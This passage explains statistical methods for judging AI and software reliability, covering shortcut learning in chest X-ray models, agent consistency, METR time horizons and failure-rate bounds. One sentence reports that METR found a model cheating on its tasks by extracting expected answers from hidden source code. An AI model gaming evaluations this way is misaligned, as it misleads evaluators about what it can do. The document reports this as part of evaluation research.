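The labels that define the slice may also be wrong. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested how well another chest X-ray model detected collapsed lungs. Its AUC was 0.84 for images with a chest drain and 0.81 for those without, a much smaller gap than Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found (0.94 and 0.77). But the drain labels for images without a collapsed lung came from software, and three of the five images they inspected showed a drain despite the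 label "no drain". Five images are too few to show how common such errors are, but they could hide a larger gap.

Some slices contain more cases that are hard for any model. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show that even the best possible model will generally perform differently across groups that differ in their mix of cases. They suggest reweighting the whole population to match a group's mix, then checking whether the gap remains.

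The same idea works for the invented night-shift patients. Suppose 60% of them are severely ill, compared with 20% of similar patients at other times. Suppose also that, at any hour, the model fails on 30% of severely ill patients and 5% of the rest. These figures give the earlier error rates of 20% at night and 10% at other times. Reweighting the comparison group to be 60% severely ill raises its error rate to 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5%, or 20%, and the gap disappears. Patients at night still face more errors, but the developers should focus on improving the model for severely ill patients at all hours.

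Pfohl and colleagues warn that this method can't show whether severe cases are inherently hard or the model handles them badly. Testers could ask doctors to assess the same cases with the same information. If the doctors do much better than the model, the cases are probably not inherently hard.

Differences in prevalence can also create a gap in error rate between slices. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the Tufts sepsis alert's error rate would rise from 13% to 20% in a slice where 30% of stays involved sepsis. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately removes this effect, although a shared threshold can still make each of them differ between slices, as it probably did between the Tufts age groups.

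Treatment can also make an accurate model look wrong. If doctors successfully treat patients whom a model identified as high-risk, fewer of them will die than predicted, and the model will seem to have overestimated their risk. Neher and Wolfson therefore try to estimate what would have happened under a reference treatment. Their estimates are most convincing in a randomised trial like GUSTO-I, because elsewhere the choice of treatment may depend on things that nobody recorded.

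### Testing the cause

The feature that a slice's cases share may not cause the failures. To test a suspected cause, researchers can balance it between groups and check whether the performance gap disappears. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, did this for models that detect collapsed lungs. Earlier studies had found that such models performed differently for men and women, even after training on equal numbers of each, but had not explained why.

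Olesen and colleagues used slice discovery on two public collections of chest X-rays and found that the best and worst slices contained different shares of images with chest drains. The models also consistently predicted a collapsed lung with higher confidence when the image showed a drain, whether or not the lung had collapsed. The models were therefore probably using the drain as a shortcut, a feature that occurs with the disease in the training data but isn't a sign of it.

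In CheXpert, one of the two collections, 23.0% of men without a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women. Among patients with a collapsed lung, about 50% of both sexes had one. A model that relies on drains should therefore raise more false alarms for men. Olesen and colleagues compared the AUCs for men and women over ten rounds of training and testing. With the natural distribution of drains, the difference was significant (*p* < 0.001). When they gave both sexes the same share of drains in the test set, the difference was no longer significant (*p* > 0.1). They conclude that drains explain much of the gap. This is good evidence, though a non-significant result doesn't prove that there is no difference, and the slices also differed in patients' other illnesses.

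The same approach suggested a second shortcut in models that detect atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air. Olesen and colleagues looked for heart monitor (ECG) wires in 100 images from each of the best and worst slices.

| Share of images with ECG wires | Worst slice | Best slice |
|---|---|---|
| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |
| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |

The model did best when wires and disease appeared together or were both absent, as it would if it relied on the wires. But Olesen and colleagues did not balance the wires between men and women, so their suggestion that wires explain the model's performance gap between the sexes for atelectasis remains a hypothesis.

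A more direct test breaks the link between the feature and the disease. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a model on X-rays in which 75% of the collapsed lungs had a drain. On test images where every collapsed lung had a drain and no other image did, the AUC was 0.995. When they reversed the pattern, the AUC fell to 0.226, so the model usually scored patients with only a drain higher than patients with only a collapsed lung. They deliberately built this link into the training data, so the results show how much damage a shortcut can do but don't measure how often hospital models have one.

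Kina and Petersen then adjusted the scores separately for images with and without drains, to cancel out the difference in prevalence between them. The AUC became 0.73 on both sets of test images, so the model had learned something about collapsed lungs besides the drains. This adjustment needs no retraining, but someone has to record whether each new image shows a drain.

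## Showing where a model can be relied on

Failing to find a weakness doesn't show that a model is strong. If a model's overall error rate is 5% and testers flag any group whose error rate is significantly higher, a group of 30 cases needs at least five errors to be flagged at the 5% significance level. A group with a true error rate of 15%, three times the overall rate, would have a 52% chance of producing four or fewer errors and not being flagged.

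As under the pessimist's rule for small groups, testers can call a model strong on a group only if the upper bound on its error rate is below a limit set in advance. If the model fails on one of the 30 cases, the measured rate is 3.3%, but the one-sided 95% upper bound is 14.9%. Testers who had set a limit of 10% could neither flag this group as weak nor call it strong. (The simultaneous bounds of Cherian and Candès apply the same logic to many groups at once.) Similarly, EvalTree's weakness profile lists only the branches it can show to be weak, so a branch missing from it is not necessarily a strength.

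A claim that a model is reliable must also name the cases it covers. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that such a claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use and documented evidence. The evidence is no longer valid when the conditions change materially, so a new prompt, tool or model version requires retesting whatever it affects.

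The Tufts data support one narrow claim of this kind. Among patients under 34, the sepsis alert went off in about 64 of 7,593 stays without sepsis, which gives an upper bound of about 1.0% on the false-alert rate. A hospital with similar patients that accepts a false-alert rate of up to 2% could rely on the alert to stay within that limit for this age group. The alert may still miss many of these patients who do have sepsis, because the upper bound on its miss rate is about 75%, so the hospital couldn't rely on it to find them.

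### Answering only when confident

Selective prediction means letting the model answer only where its confidence passes a threshold and sending the rest to a person. Testers measure the effect by calculating the error rate among the test cases above each possible threshold and plotting it against the share of cases answered. If the model's confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the error rate falls as the model answers fewer cases. A roughly flat curve means that a stricter threshold gives people more work without making the model's remaining answers much more accurate.

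The table gives four points on such a curve for an invented test of 2,000 cases.

| Share answered | Cases answered | Errors | Error rate | Upper bound, threshold fixed in advance | Upper bound, threshold chosen from ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,000 | 100 | 5.0% | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| 80% | 1,600 | 32 | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| 60% | 1,200 | 6 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| 40% | 800 | 3 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

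At the third threshold, the model makes 6 errors in 1,200 confident cases. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the error rate at 95% confidence is B(0.95; 7, 1,194), or about 1.0%. This bound is valid if the testers fixed the threshold before they saw the results. If they tried ten thresholds and kept the one they liked best, a Bonferroni correction divides the 5% risk by ten, and the bound becomes B(0.995; 7, 1,194), or about 1.3%. A hospital that requires a bound of at most 1.2% would approve the model in the first case and reject it in the second.

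As with slices, testers can avoid this correction by choosing the threshold on one set of cases and measuring the error rate on another. Raising the threshold further here, so that the model answers only 40% of cases, slightly lowers the measured error rate but doesn't improve the bound, because the bound is then based on fewer cases.

A low error rate among confident cases can hide a high rate of missed diagnoses. A sepsis model may be most confident about patients who are plainly well, so the 1,200 cases might include only 12 with sepsis. If all six errors were missed diagnoses, the model would have missed half the patients with sepsis. A safety claim should therefore bound the miss rate separately. The other 800 cases contain 94 errors, about 12%, so staff who tend to accept the model's suggestions would need to be much more careful with these.

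The 1.0% bound holds even if the model is poorly calibrated. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. The bound comes from counting errors above a threshold, so it would be the same if the model reported 70% confidence on those cases instead of 99%. Calibration matters when people treat the reported confidence as the probability that the model is right. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) imagine a team that automatically blocks software changes when a reviewing agent is more than 85% confident of a bug. If the agent's warnings at 90% confidence are right only 55% of the time, the team will block many good changes.

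A change in the mix of cases is more dangerous, because it can invalidate the bound even if the model does not change. Suppose 2% of the confident cases are transplant patients, and the model is wrong on 10% of them and 0.3% of the others. The error rate is then about 0.5%, as in the test. If the hospital opens a transplant unit and transplant patients rise to 10% of the confident cases, the error rate becomes 0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1.3%, even though the model is just as confident as before.

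### Agents that succeed once and fail the next time

To be reliable at a task, an AI agent also has to succeed at it repeatedly. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents using 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 of the 50 tasks in τ-bench that simulate airline customer service, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. Each agent tried every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it.

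The study measures outcome consistency as

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at the task. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The table applies the formula to three hypothetical agents that each succeed in 90% of runs.

| Success rate on each task | Outcome consistency | Chance of succeeding ten times in a row |
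|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 0.64 | 35% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the rest | 0.68 | 55% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the rest | 1.00 | 90% |

The first agent's 35% is the lowest possible figure for an agent with a 90% average and independent runs. Over 50 runs, the first agent's chance of succeeding every time falls to about 0.5%. To have a 90% chance of ten successes in a row, it would need a success rate of about 99% per run.

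Outcome consistency is only a rough guide to this. The first two agents have similar scores but very different chances of ten successes, and an agent that failed every task every time would score a perfect 1. The score is also too high on average when there are few runs. With five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every attempt would average 0.2 instead of 0. The pessimistic measure that Bjarnason and colleagues recommend, how often several runs all succeed, is probably a better guide.

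Robustness is the ratio of accuracy under changed conditions to normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 60% to 54% when users phrase their requests differently scores 0.9. Rabanser and colleagues changed conditions by rewording instructions, altering data formats, and injecting faults such as timeouts, with a 20% chance of a fault on each tool call. The ratio can hide failures, since an agent that newly fails ten tasks and newly solves ten others still scores 1.

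To measure predictability, they asked each agent after every task how confident it was that it had succeeded. They then calculated

calibration = 1 − the sum, over confidence bands, of (share of tasks in band) × |success rate − average confidence|

Brier score = 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)²

where *c* is the agent's confidence in a task, and *y* is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. A third measure, discrimination, is the AUC of the confidence scores, with successful tasks as the true cases. Selective prediction depends on discrimination. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence has perfect calibration, but its confidence can't tell anyone which answers to check.

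Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents often failed to repeat their successes, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. *New Paper*, an announcement of an earlier version of the study, gives outcome consistency scores from 30% to 75%. Rabanser and colleagues later acknowledged a mistake in how an earlier preprint stated the calculation, so the range is only a rough indication.

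Most agents handled faults and altered formats well, but rewording the instructions sharply reduced accuracy for several models on GAIA. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. On open-ended tasks, then, recent agents are better at estimating how often they fail but no better at recognising when they fail.

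The overall score depends more on accuracy than Rabanser and colleagues suggest. It averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score, and the Brier score rises with accuracy even if the agent cannot predict which tasks it will fail. An agent that always reports its true success rate scores 0.84 if that rate is 80% and 0.95 if it is 95%. If anything, this makes the slow growth in the overall score more striking. But the τ-bench results rest on only 26 tasks. If an agent ran each task once and solved 21, the Wilson interval for its accuracy would be 62% to 91%.

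Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their average score so that good scores elsewhere can't hide rare but severe harm. They also think that how reliable an agent must be should depend on how it is used. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant if a person checks its work, but it would be unacceptable working without supervision.

### How the required success rate changes the answer

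Whether an agent can do a task depends heavily on how often it has to succeed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this with time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks (2025)* defines the 50% time horizon as how long people typically need for tasks that the AI completes half the time. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on its tasks, runs the agent on them, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people took. The 80% horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 80%.

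METR's 50% horizon for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to a forum summary of METR's results in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% shortened the horizon by a factor of more than five. METR (2026) has since re-estimated its horizons with a larger set of tasks, and the new values generally fall within the old confidence intervals.

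High-stakes work usually needs much more than 80%. If the curve is logistic in the logarithm of the task's length, the horizon at a success rate *q* is

horizon at *q* = 50% horizon × ((1 − *q*) ÷ *q*)^(1/*β*)

where *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two GPT-5 figures imply a *β* of about 0.81. By this formula, the 90% horizon would be about 9 minutes and the 99% horizon about half a minute. The second figure is an extrapolation far beyond what the data can support, and METR does not report 99% horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that the results would be sensitive to broken tasks. If one task in a hundred were impossible to complete, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 99%.

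A model's success rate at its 50% horizon can average over tasks it always completes and tasks it always fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user could rely on GPT-5 for the first third if they could tell in advance which tasks those were, but the horizon doesn't identify them.

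The test no longer measures newer models reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) describes a version of METR's chart in which the model's 80% horizon is about 4 hours. METR (2026) found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, such as extracting the expected answer from hidden source code. The model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR (2026) based its capability tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on only five tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder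 to measure.

METR also cautions that its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clearer goals than most real work. The people it times are skilled but new to each task, so someone who already knew the project would probably be faster. Using company data, Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on real tasks is about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. He calculates that estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Differences in how people estimated task lengths may explain part of the gap, perhaps as much as a factor of ten. Even so, a benchmark horizon doesn't guarantee the same horizon on a company's own work.

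### Estimating how much of use the test left out

A claim of strength covers only kinds of cases that the testers tried, so it helps to know what share of actual use falls outside them. Good-Turing estimation, which dates from 1953, gives an answer from the test data alone. Suppose that testers sort *n* randomly drawn cases into kinds, such as combinations of ward, age band and main complaint, and that *f*₁ of the kinds appear exactly once. Then

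share of use in kinds never tested ≈ *f*₁ ÷ *n*

The reason is that when we set aside one case, its kind is missing from the others only if it appears once in the whole sample. Doing this for each of the *n* cases gives *f*₁ cases whose kind is missing from the rest, so the next new case should be of an unseen kind about *f*₁/*n* of the time.

One test case of a kind is hardly enough to establish a strength, so Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, consider the share of use in kinds with fewer than some minimum number of cases. Setting aside each case in turn works here too. With a minimum of *k*, it gives

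share of use in kinds with fewer than *k* cases ≈ (*f*₁ + 2*f*₂ + … + *kf*ₖ) ÷ *n*

where *f*₂ is the number of kinds that appear twice, and so on. In an invented test of 500 cases, 40 kinds appear once, 15 twice, 10 three times, 5 four times and 6 five times. About 40 ÷ 500, or 8%, of future cases will be of a kind the testers never saw. If they want at least five cases of each kind, the share with too little data is (40 + 30 + 30 + 20 + 30) ÷ 500, or 30%.

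Pal and colleagues applied the idea to windows of movement data from wrist sensors and to 275 hospital admissions, sorted by main diagnosis. In both datasets, about 95% of use fell in kinds with fewer than five cases. They calculated these figures by assuming that each kind's share of use equals its share of the sample. This leaves out the last term of the formula, so the figures are not Good-Turing estimates. Under the same assumption, the invented test would give 24% instead of 30%, and the share of use in kinds never seen would always be zero.

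Pal and colleagues seem to go too far in treating the match between the two datasets as evidence that poor coverage is a general property of machine learning in use, because the result depends on how finely they divide the cases. When they divided the movement data in a third dataset into 14 kinds, then 44 and then 78, the share with too little data rose each time. The hospital sample was also small, with 275 admissions, and the 95% figure means that only about 14 of them had a diagnosis that occurred at least five times.

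The estimate assumes that the cases are independent draws from actual use. The third dataset doesn't fit this assumption well, because it consists of overlapping five-second windows from two people. The method also can't account for a new kind of patient who starts arriving after the test.

A model doesn't necessarily fail on rare kinds of cases. Pal and colleagues treat overall accuracy as a weighted average of accuracy on the well-covered kinds and accuracy on the rest. If the rest make up 30% of use and accuracy on the well-covered kinds is 99%, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 69% to 99%. The testers can claim a strength for the well-covered 70%, but to claim one for the rest they need either more data or a good reason to expect similar results there.

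### Predicting success on unfamiliar tasks

One possible reason to rely on a model for new tasks is that they demand only abilities it has already shown. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model with written criteria to rate test questions on 18 kinds of demand, such as reasoning or specialist knowledge. The tested model's ability profile gives, for each kind, roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A separate program learns to predict from a question's demands whether the model will answer it correctly.

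A description of the demands a task makes should carry over to new tasks better than a subject label does. Two questions about medicines may have little in common if one asks for a fact and the other requires a long calculation. But a dosing problem may make the same demands as an engineering problem the model has already solved.

Zhou and colleagues tested the approach on 15 language models and 63 tasks. It predicted success on individual questions better than predictors based on embeddings or a fine-tuned language model, and its advantage was clearest on tasks and benchmarks it had not been trained on. But doing better than other predictors doesn't guarantee that its error rate will stay below a given limit. It can also miss causes of failure that the 18 scales don't measure, such as an unusual file format.

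A predicted strength is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test on fresh cases. Suppose the predictor gives a model at least a 95% chance of success on each of several thousand new questions. The testers could draw 300 at random and have experts mark the answers. If 6 answers were wrong, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3.9%, which is low enough to support a claim that the model fails on fewer than 5% of such questions.

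## How much testing a rare failure needs

Testers can use a few hundred cases to confirm that a failure rate is below 5%. For failures that could kill someone, the highest acceptable rate may be one in a million or lower, and any test of practical size will probably produce no failures. A test without failures is still evidence that the rate isn't high, because a high rate would probably have produced at least one.

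### The bound after a clean test

If a model fails on each case independently with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a model handles n independent test cases without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 cases without a failure, for example, the bound is about 1%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.00. The formula approximates the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound for zero failures.

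When failures are rare, their number approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean *m* = *np*. After *k* failures, the bound is the rate at which *k* or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

e⁻ᵐ × (1 + *m* + *m*² ÷ 2 + … + *m*ᵏ ÷ *k*!) = 0.05

The solutions are *m* = 3.00 for no failures, 4.74 for one and 6.30 for two, and dividing each by *n* gives the bound. The table shows how many cases these bounds require.

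| Upper bound | Cases with no failures | Cases with one failure | Cases with two failures | Time for the clean test at 10,000 cases a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 474 | 630 | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,740 | 6,300 | 7 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 | 63,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 | 630,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.74 million | 6.3 million | 10 months |
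| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 47.4 million | 63 million | 8 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 474 million | 630 million | 82 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.74 billion | 6.3 billion | 820 years |

Requiring a test with no failures keeps the number of cases down, but good models will often not pass. A model whose true failure rate is half the limit has a 22% chance of passing, and one whose rate is a tenth of the limit has a 74% chance. If the testers plan from the start to allow two failures, the chance for the model at a tenth of the limit rises to 97%, but they need about twice as many cases.

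Testers have to choose the number of allowed failures in advance. Suppose they plan a test that allows no failures, see one, extend the test to the size that allows one failure, see another, and extend it again to allow two. A model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass at one of the three stages about 9% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

The bound can also be falsely reassuring when a model has many users. A test of 10,000 cases will usually miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses, but ten million uses would produce about 100 such failures. If the test finds no failures, the testers can conclude only that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, which would allow as many as 3,000 failures in ten million uses. To lower that limit to one failure, they would need to test 30 million cases without a failure.

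### The limits of testing for extreme reliability

Engineers faced this problem long before modern machine learning. Regulators commonly require the critical systems of a civil airliner to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

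They ask what someone with no prior view of a program's reliability should believe after it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. Under their Bayesian model of ignorance,

probability of surviving another *t* hours = *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

The program therefore has only an even chance of running for as long as it already has without failing. To have an even chance of running for a billion more hours, it must already have run for a billion without failing. If someone wants an even chance of a million hours but can test for only a thousand, their confidence must come almost entirely from what they believed before the test.

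Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA, also in 1993. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which gives it a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. Testers would expect to wait 1.1 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

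Both papers also reject obvious shortcuts, such as fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control program whose total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while its estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testing finds the common faults first, so each later fix takes longer to reach and improves the program less. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to one experimental program and calculated that finding the last fault that kept the program from meeting the airliner standard would take about 340,000 years.

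Another shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If the versions failed independently, they would rarely fail together, but an input that one version gets wrong is probably difficult for the others too. Butler and Finelli calculate that if two versions failed together once in ten million hours, testers would need over 1,000 years for a reasonable chance of seeing it happen.

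They allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs infrequently but run quickly in tests. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait for the first failure falls from 1.1 million years to about 16 months. This exception could apply to many language models and medical models, which testers can run quickly on stored cases. But testers also need enough different cases, and someone has to check the answers. Bounding a failure rate at one in a million hospital stays takes three million stays without a failure. The three Tufts hospitals would need about 20 years to supply that many, and running the model repeatedly on the same stays wouldn't help.

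Extremely reliable software may still be possible, but these arguments suggest that it is difficult to know beforehand that software is that reliable. Littlewood and Strigini accept that some complex products, such as telephone switches, had achieved very high reliability, which people knew from the records of many copies in use. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, though it notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

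### How far a driverless car would have to drive

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for RAND, an American research organisation. Crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles on American roads in 2013. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

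A real fleet will eventually have a fatal crash, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars must drive to estimate the rate to within 20%, and how far to show that they are 20% safer than human drivers. The times in brackets are for the same hundred cars.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without failure to match the human rate | 275 million (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
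| Miles to estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Miles to show a 20% improvement | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The last row comes from the formula

*n* = *a* × [(1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (*h* − *a*)]²

where *h* is the human rate and *a* is the car's. The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the safer cars about 99. A count of 99 typically varies by about 10 from chance alone, so a gap of 25 is just large enough. If the cars were only 5% safer, the distance would rise to 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the hundred cars.

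Larger improvements are much easier to show, but the formula doesn't suit them because it assumes many deaths. For a car ten times as safe as a human driver, it gives about 70 million miles, which is less than even a perfect car would need. The bound for one failure is more reliable here. A fleet that covers 435 million miles with at most one death has shown that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, and a fleet ten times as safe as they are would have a 92% chance of doing so.

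The human rate also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. These figures include motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile, and leaving them out would lower the rate and raise the required distance. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish safety through test driving alone and also need methods such as simulation and accelerated testing, which makes failures more common than in ordinary use.

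### Counting evidence from before the test

The calculation of 275 million miles doesn't include anything engineers knew about the car beforehand. A Bayesian analysis can include such knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution. An engineer may have good reasons to think a car has probably met its design goal without being able to say how likely each possible failure rate is. When a test contains few or no failures, the parts of the prior that the engineer can't justify can decide the result.

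Conservative Bayesian inference, which dates from 2011, doesn't require the assessor to invent a full prior. The assessor states only the belief they can defend, considers every prior consistent with it, and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the safety claim. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to tests in which failures occur and compared it with the RAND figures.

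Suppose that the required limit is *p*, the engineers aimed for a stricter goal *g*, and the assessor has confidence *θ* that they achieved it. After a clean test, the worst prior puts all of *θ* exactly at *g*, because a better system would be more likely to produce the clean result. It puts the remaining 1 − *θ* just above *p*, because those are the unacceptable systems most likely to get through the test. Bayes' rule then gives

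confidence that the rate is within *p* = *θ*(1 − *g*)ⁿ ÷ [*θ*(1 − *g*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Suppose a hospital will accept at most one failure in 1,000 prescriptions from a program that checks drug doses. The developers aimed for one in 10,000, and an assessor is 80% confident that they achieved it. Out of 1,000 such programs, then, 800 would fail once in 10,000 prescriptions, and we assume the other 200 would fail slightly more than once in 1,000. About 655 of the first group and 27 of the second would get through 2,000 test prescriptions without failing. If the program passes this test, the assessor's confidence that it meets the developers' goal therefore rises to 655 ÷ 682, or 96%.

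Rearranging the formula gives the number of clean trials needed for 95% confidence:

*n* ≈ ln[19 × (1 − *θ*) ÷ *θ*] ÷ (*p* − *g*)

For the dose checker, this is about 1,730, compared with 3,000 by the ordinary bound. Zhao and colleagues assumed that a car company aims for a fatality rate one-hundredth that of human drivers. If we start out 90% confident that the company succeeded, the car must drive 69 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. That is a quarter of the RAND figure, but over three times the distance Waymo had driven autonomously when they wrote their paper. If we start out only 10% confident, the car must drive 476 million miles without a death.

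The next table gives the miles needed to show that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. The 50% row and the figures for one death are calculated from the same theorem.

| Prior confidence that the car met its goal | No deaths | One death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 2.0 billion |
| 50% | 273 million | 1.8 billion |
| 90% | 69 million | 1.6 billion |
| Ordinary bound, with no prior | 275 million | 435 million |

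The method therefore reduces the required miles only if the assessor starts out at least about 50% confident and no one dies. A single death raises the requirement well above the ordinary bound, whatever the assessor's prior confidence. After a death, the worst prior is one under which a car that met its goal would be almost perfect, so the death is strong evidence that this car did not meet it.

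The amount of testing needed depends on the lowest fatality rate the assessor considers possible. Zhao and colleagues set this floor at one death in 10¹⁵ miles, to allow for events such as a burst tyre. Raising it to one in 10¹² miles would reduce the 1.6 billion miles to about 0.9 billion. An assessor should therefore justify the floor as carefully as the prior confidence.

No amount of failure-free driving can show that the car's failure rate is below its goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates that low. To make that claim, the assessor would first have to justify a belief about those rates.

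### Trials that affect one another

All these calculations assume that trials are independent, but failures often cluster. A self-driving car in a snowstorm may make one mistake after another, and a program with corrupted memory may keep failing until someone restarts it.

Suppose that after one failure, the next trial fails with probability *q*. For the same overall failure rate, a higher *q* means fewer, longer bursts of failures, which a test is more likely to miss. If *q* is well above the overall failure rate, the bound after a clean test is roughly

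3 ÷ [*n*(1 − *q*)]

With *q* = 0.9, the bound is ten times as high as for independent trials. We can't estimate *q* from a test with no failures, because there is no failure for another to follow.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use conservative Bayesian inference that allows for correlation between test results. They find that further successful testing can eventually lower an assessor's confidence, and that testing with some failures can give more confidence than testing with none. This can happen because isolated failures suggest that failures don't come in long bursts.

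The dose checkers show how more clean trials can lower confidence. Suppose 20 of the 200 unacceptable programs fail only in bursts so long and so far apart that a test almost always misses them. After 4,000 clean trials, about 536 good programs, 3 ordinary bad ones and the 20 that fail in bursts remain, so the assessor's confidence is 96%. After 30,000 clean trials, only about 40 good programs remain, because even they fail once in 10,000 trials, but nearly all of the 20 are still there, so confidence drops to 67%.

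Salako and Zhao also find cases where assuming independence is still conservative. Testers can't know whether theirs is one of them without some evidence about how failures arise, so they should spread their trials over different days, places and conditions, and restart the system between trials where that matches real use.

When a test finds no failures, the bound on the failure rate also depends on how many failures the grader can detect. If it detects only 80% of them, the bound rises from 3 ÷ *n* to 3.75 ÷ *n*. False alarms matter less here because experts can recheck them.

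### Changed software and unfamiliar conditions

Developers usually keep updating a system while they test it, so many of the trials may involve versions that no longer exist. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse the program could become. A long trend of improvement doesn't rule this out. Zhao and colleagues point out that a forecast based on the trend won't reflect a bad update until the next failure.

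They calculate how much an old version's record can count towards a new one. Suppose Version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is just enough under the 90% prior. If the assessor is certain that Version B is no more dangerous, B needs no further testing. If they are 99% sure, B needs to drive about 19 million miles without a death, and if they are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million.

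The last figure is larger than the 69 million that A needed from scratch because the 90% confidence in the design goal applied only to A. For B, the assessor has stated only that it is probably no worse than A. If the same design evidence also supports B directly, the assessor should include it in the calculation.

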